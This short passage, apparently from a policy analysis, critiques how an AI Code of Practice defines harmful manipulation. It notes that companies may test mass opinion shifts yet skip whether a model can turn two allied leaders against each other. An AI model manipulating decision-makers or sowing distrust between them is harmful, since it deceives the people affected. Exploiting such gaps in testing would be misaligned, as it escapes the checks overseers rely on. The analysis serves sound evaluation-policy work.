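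The Code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or individual decision-makers in important positions. It therefore covers targeting a faction's leaders, which seems to be the approach most likely to work against a faction. But the Code leaves companies considerable freedom in choosing their tests. A company could measure how far its model shifts the opinions of thousands of separate volunteers without checking whether the model can make two allies stop trusting each other.
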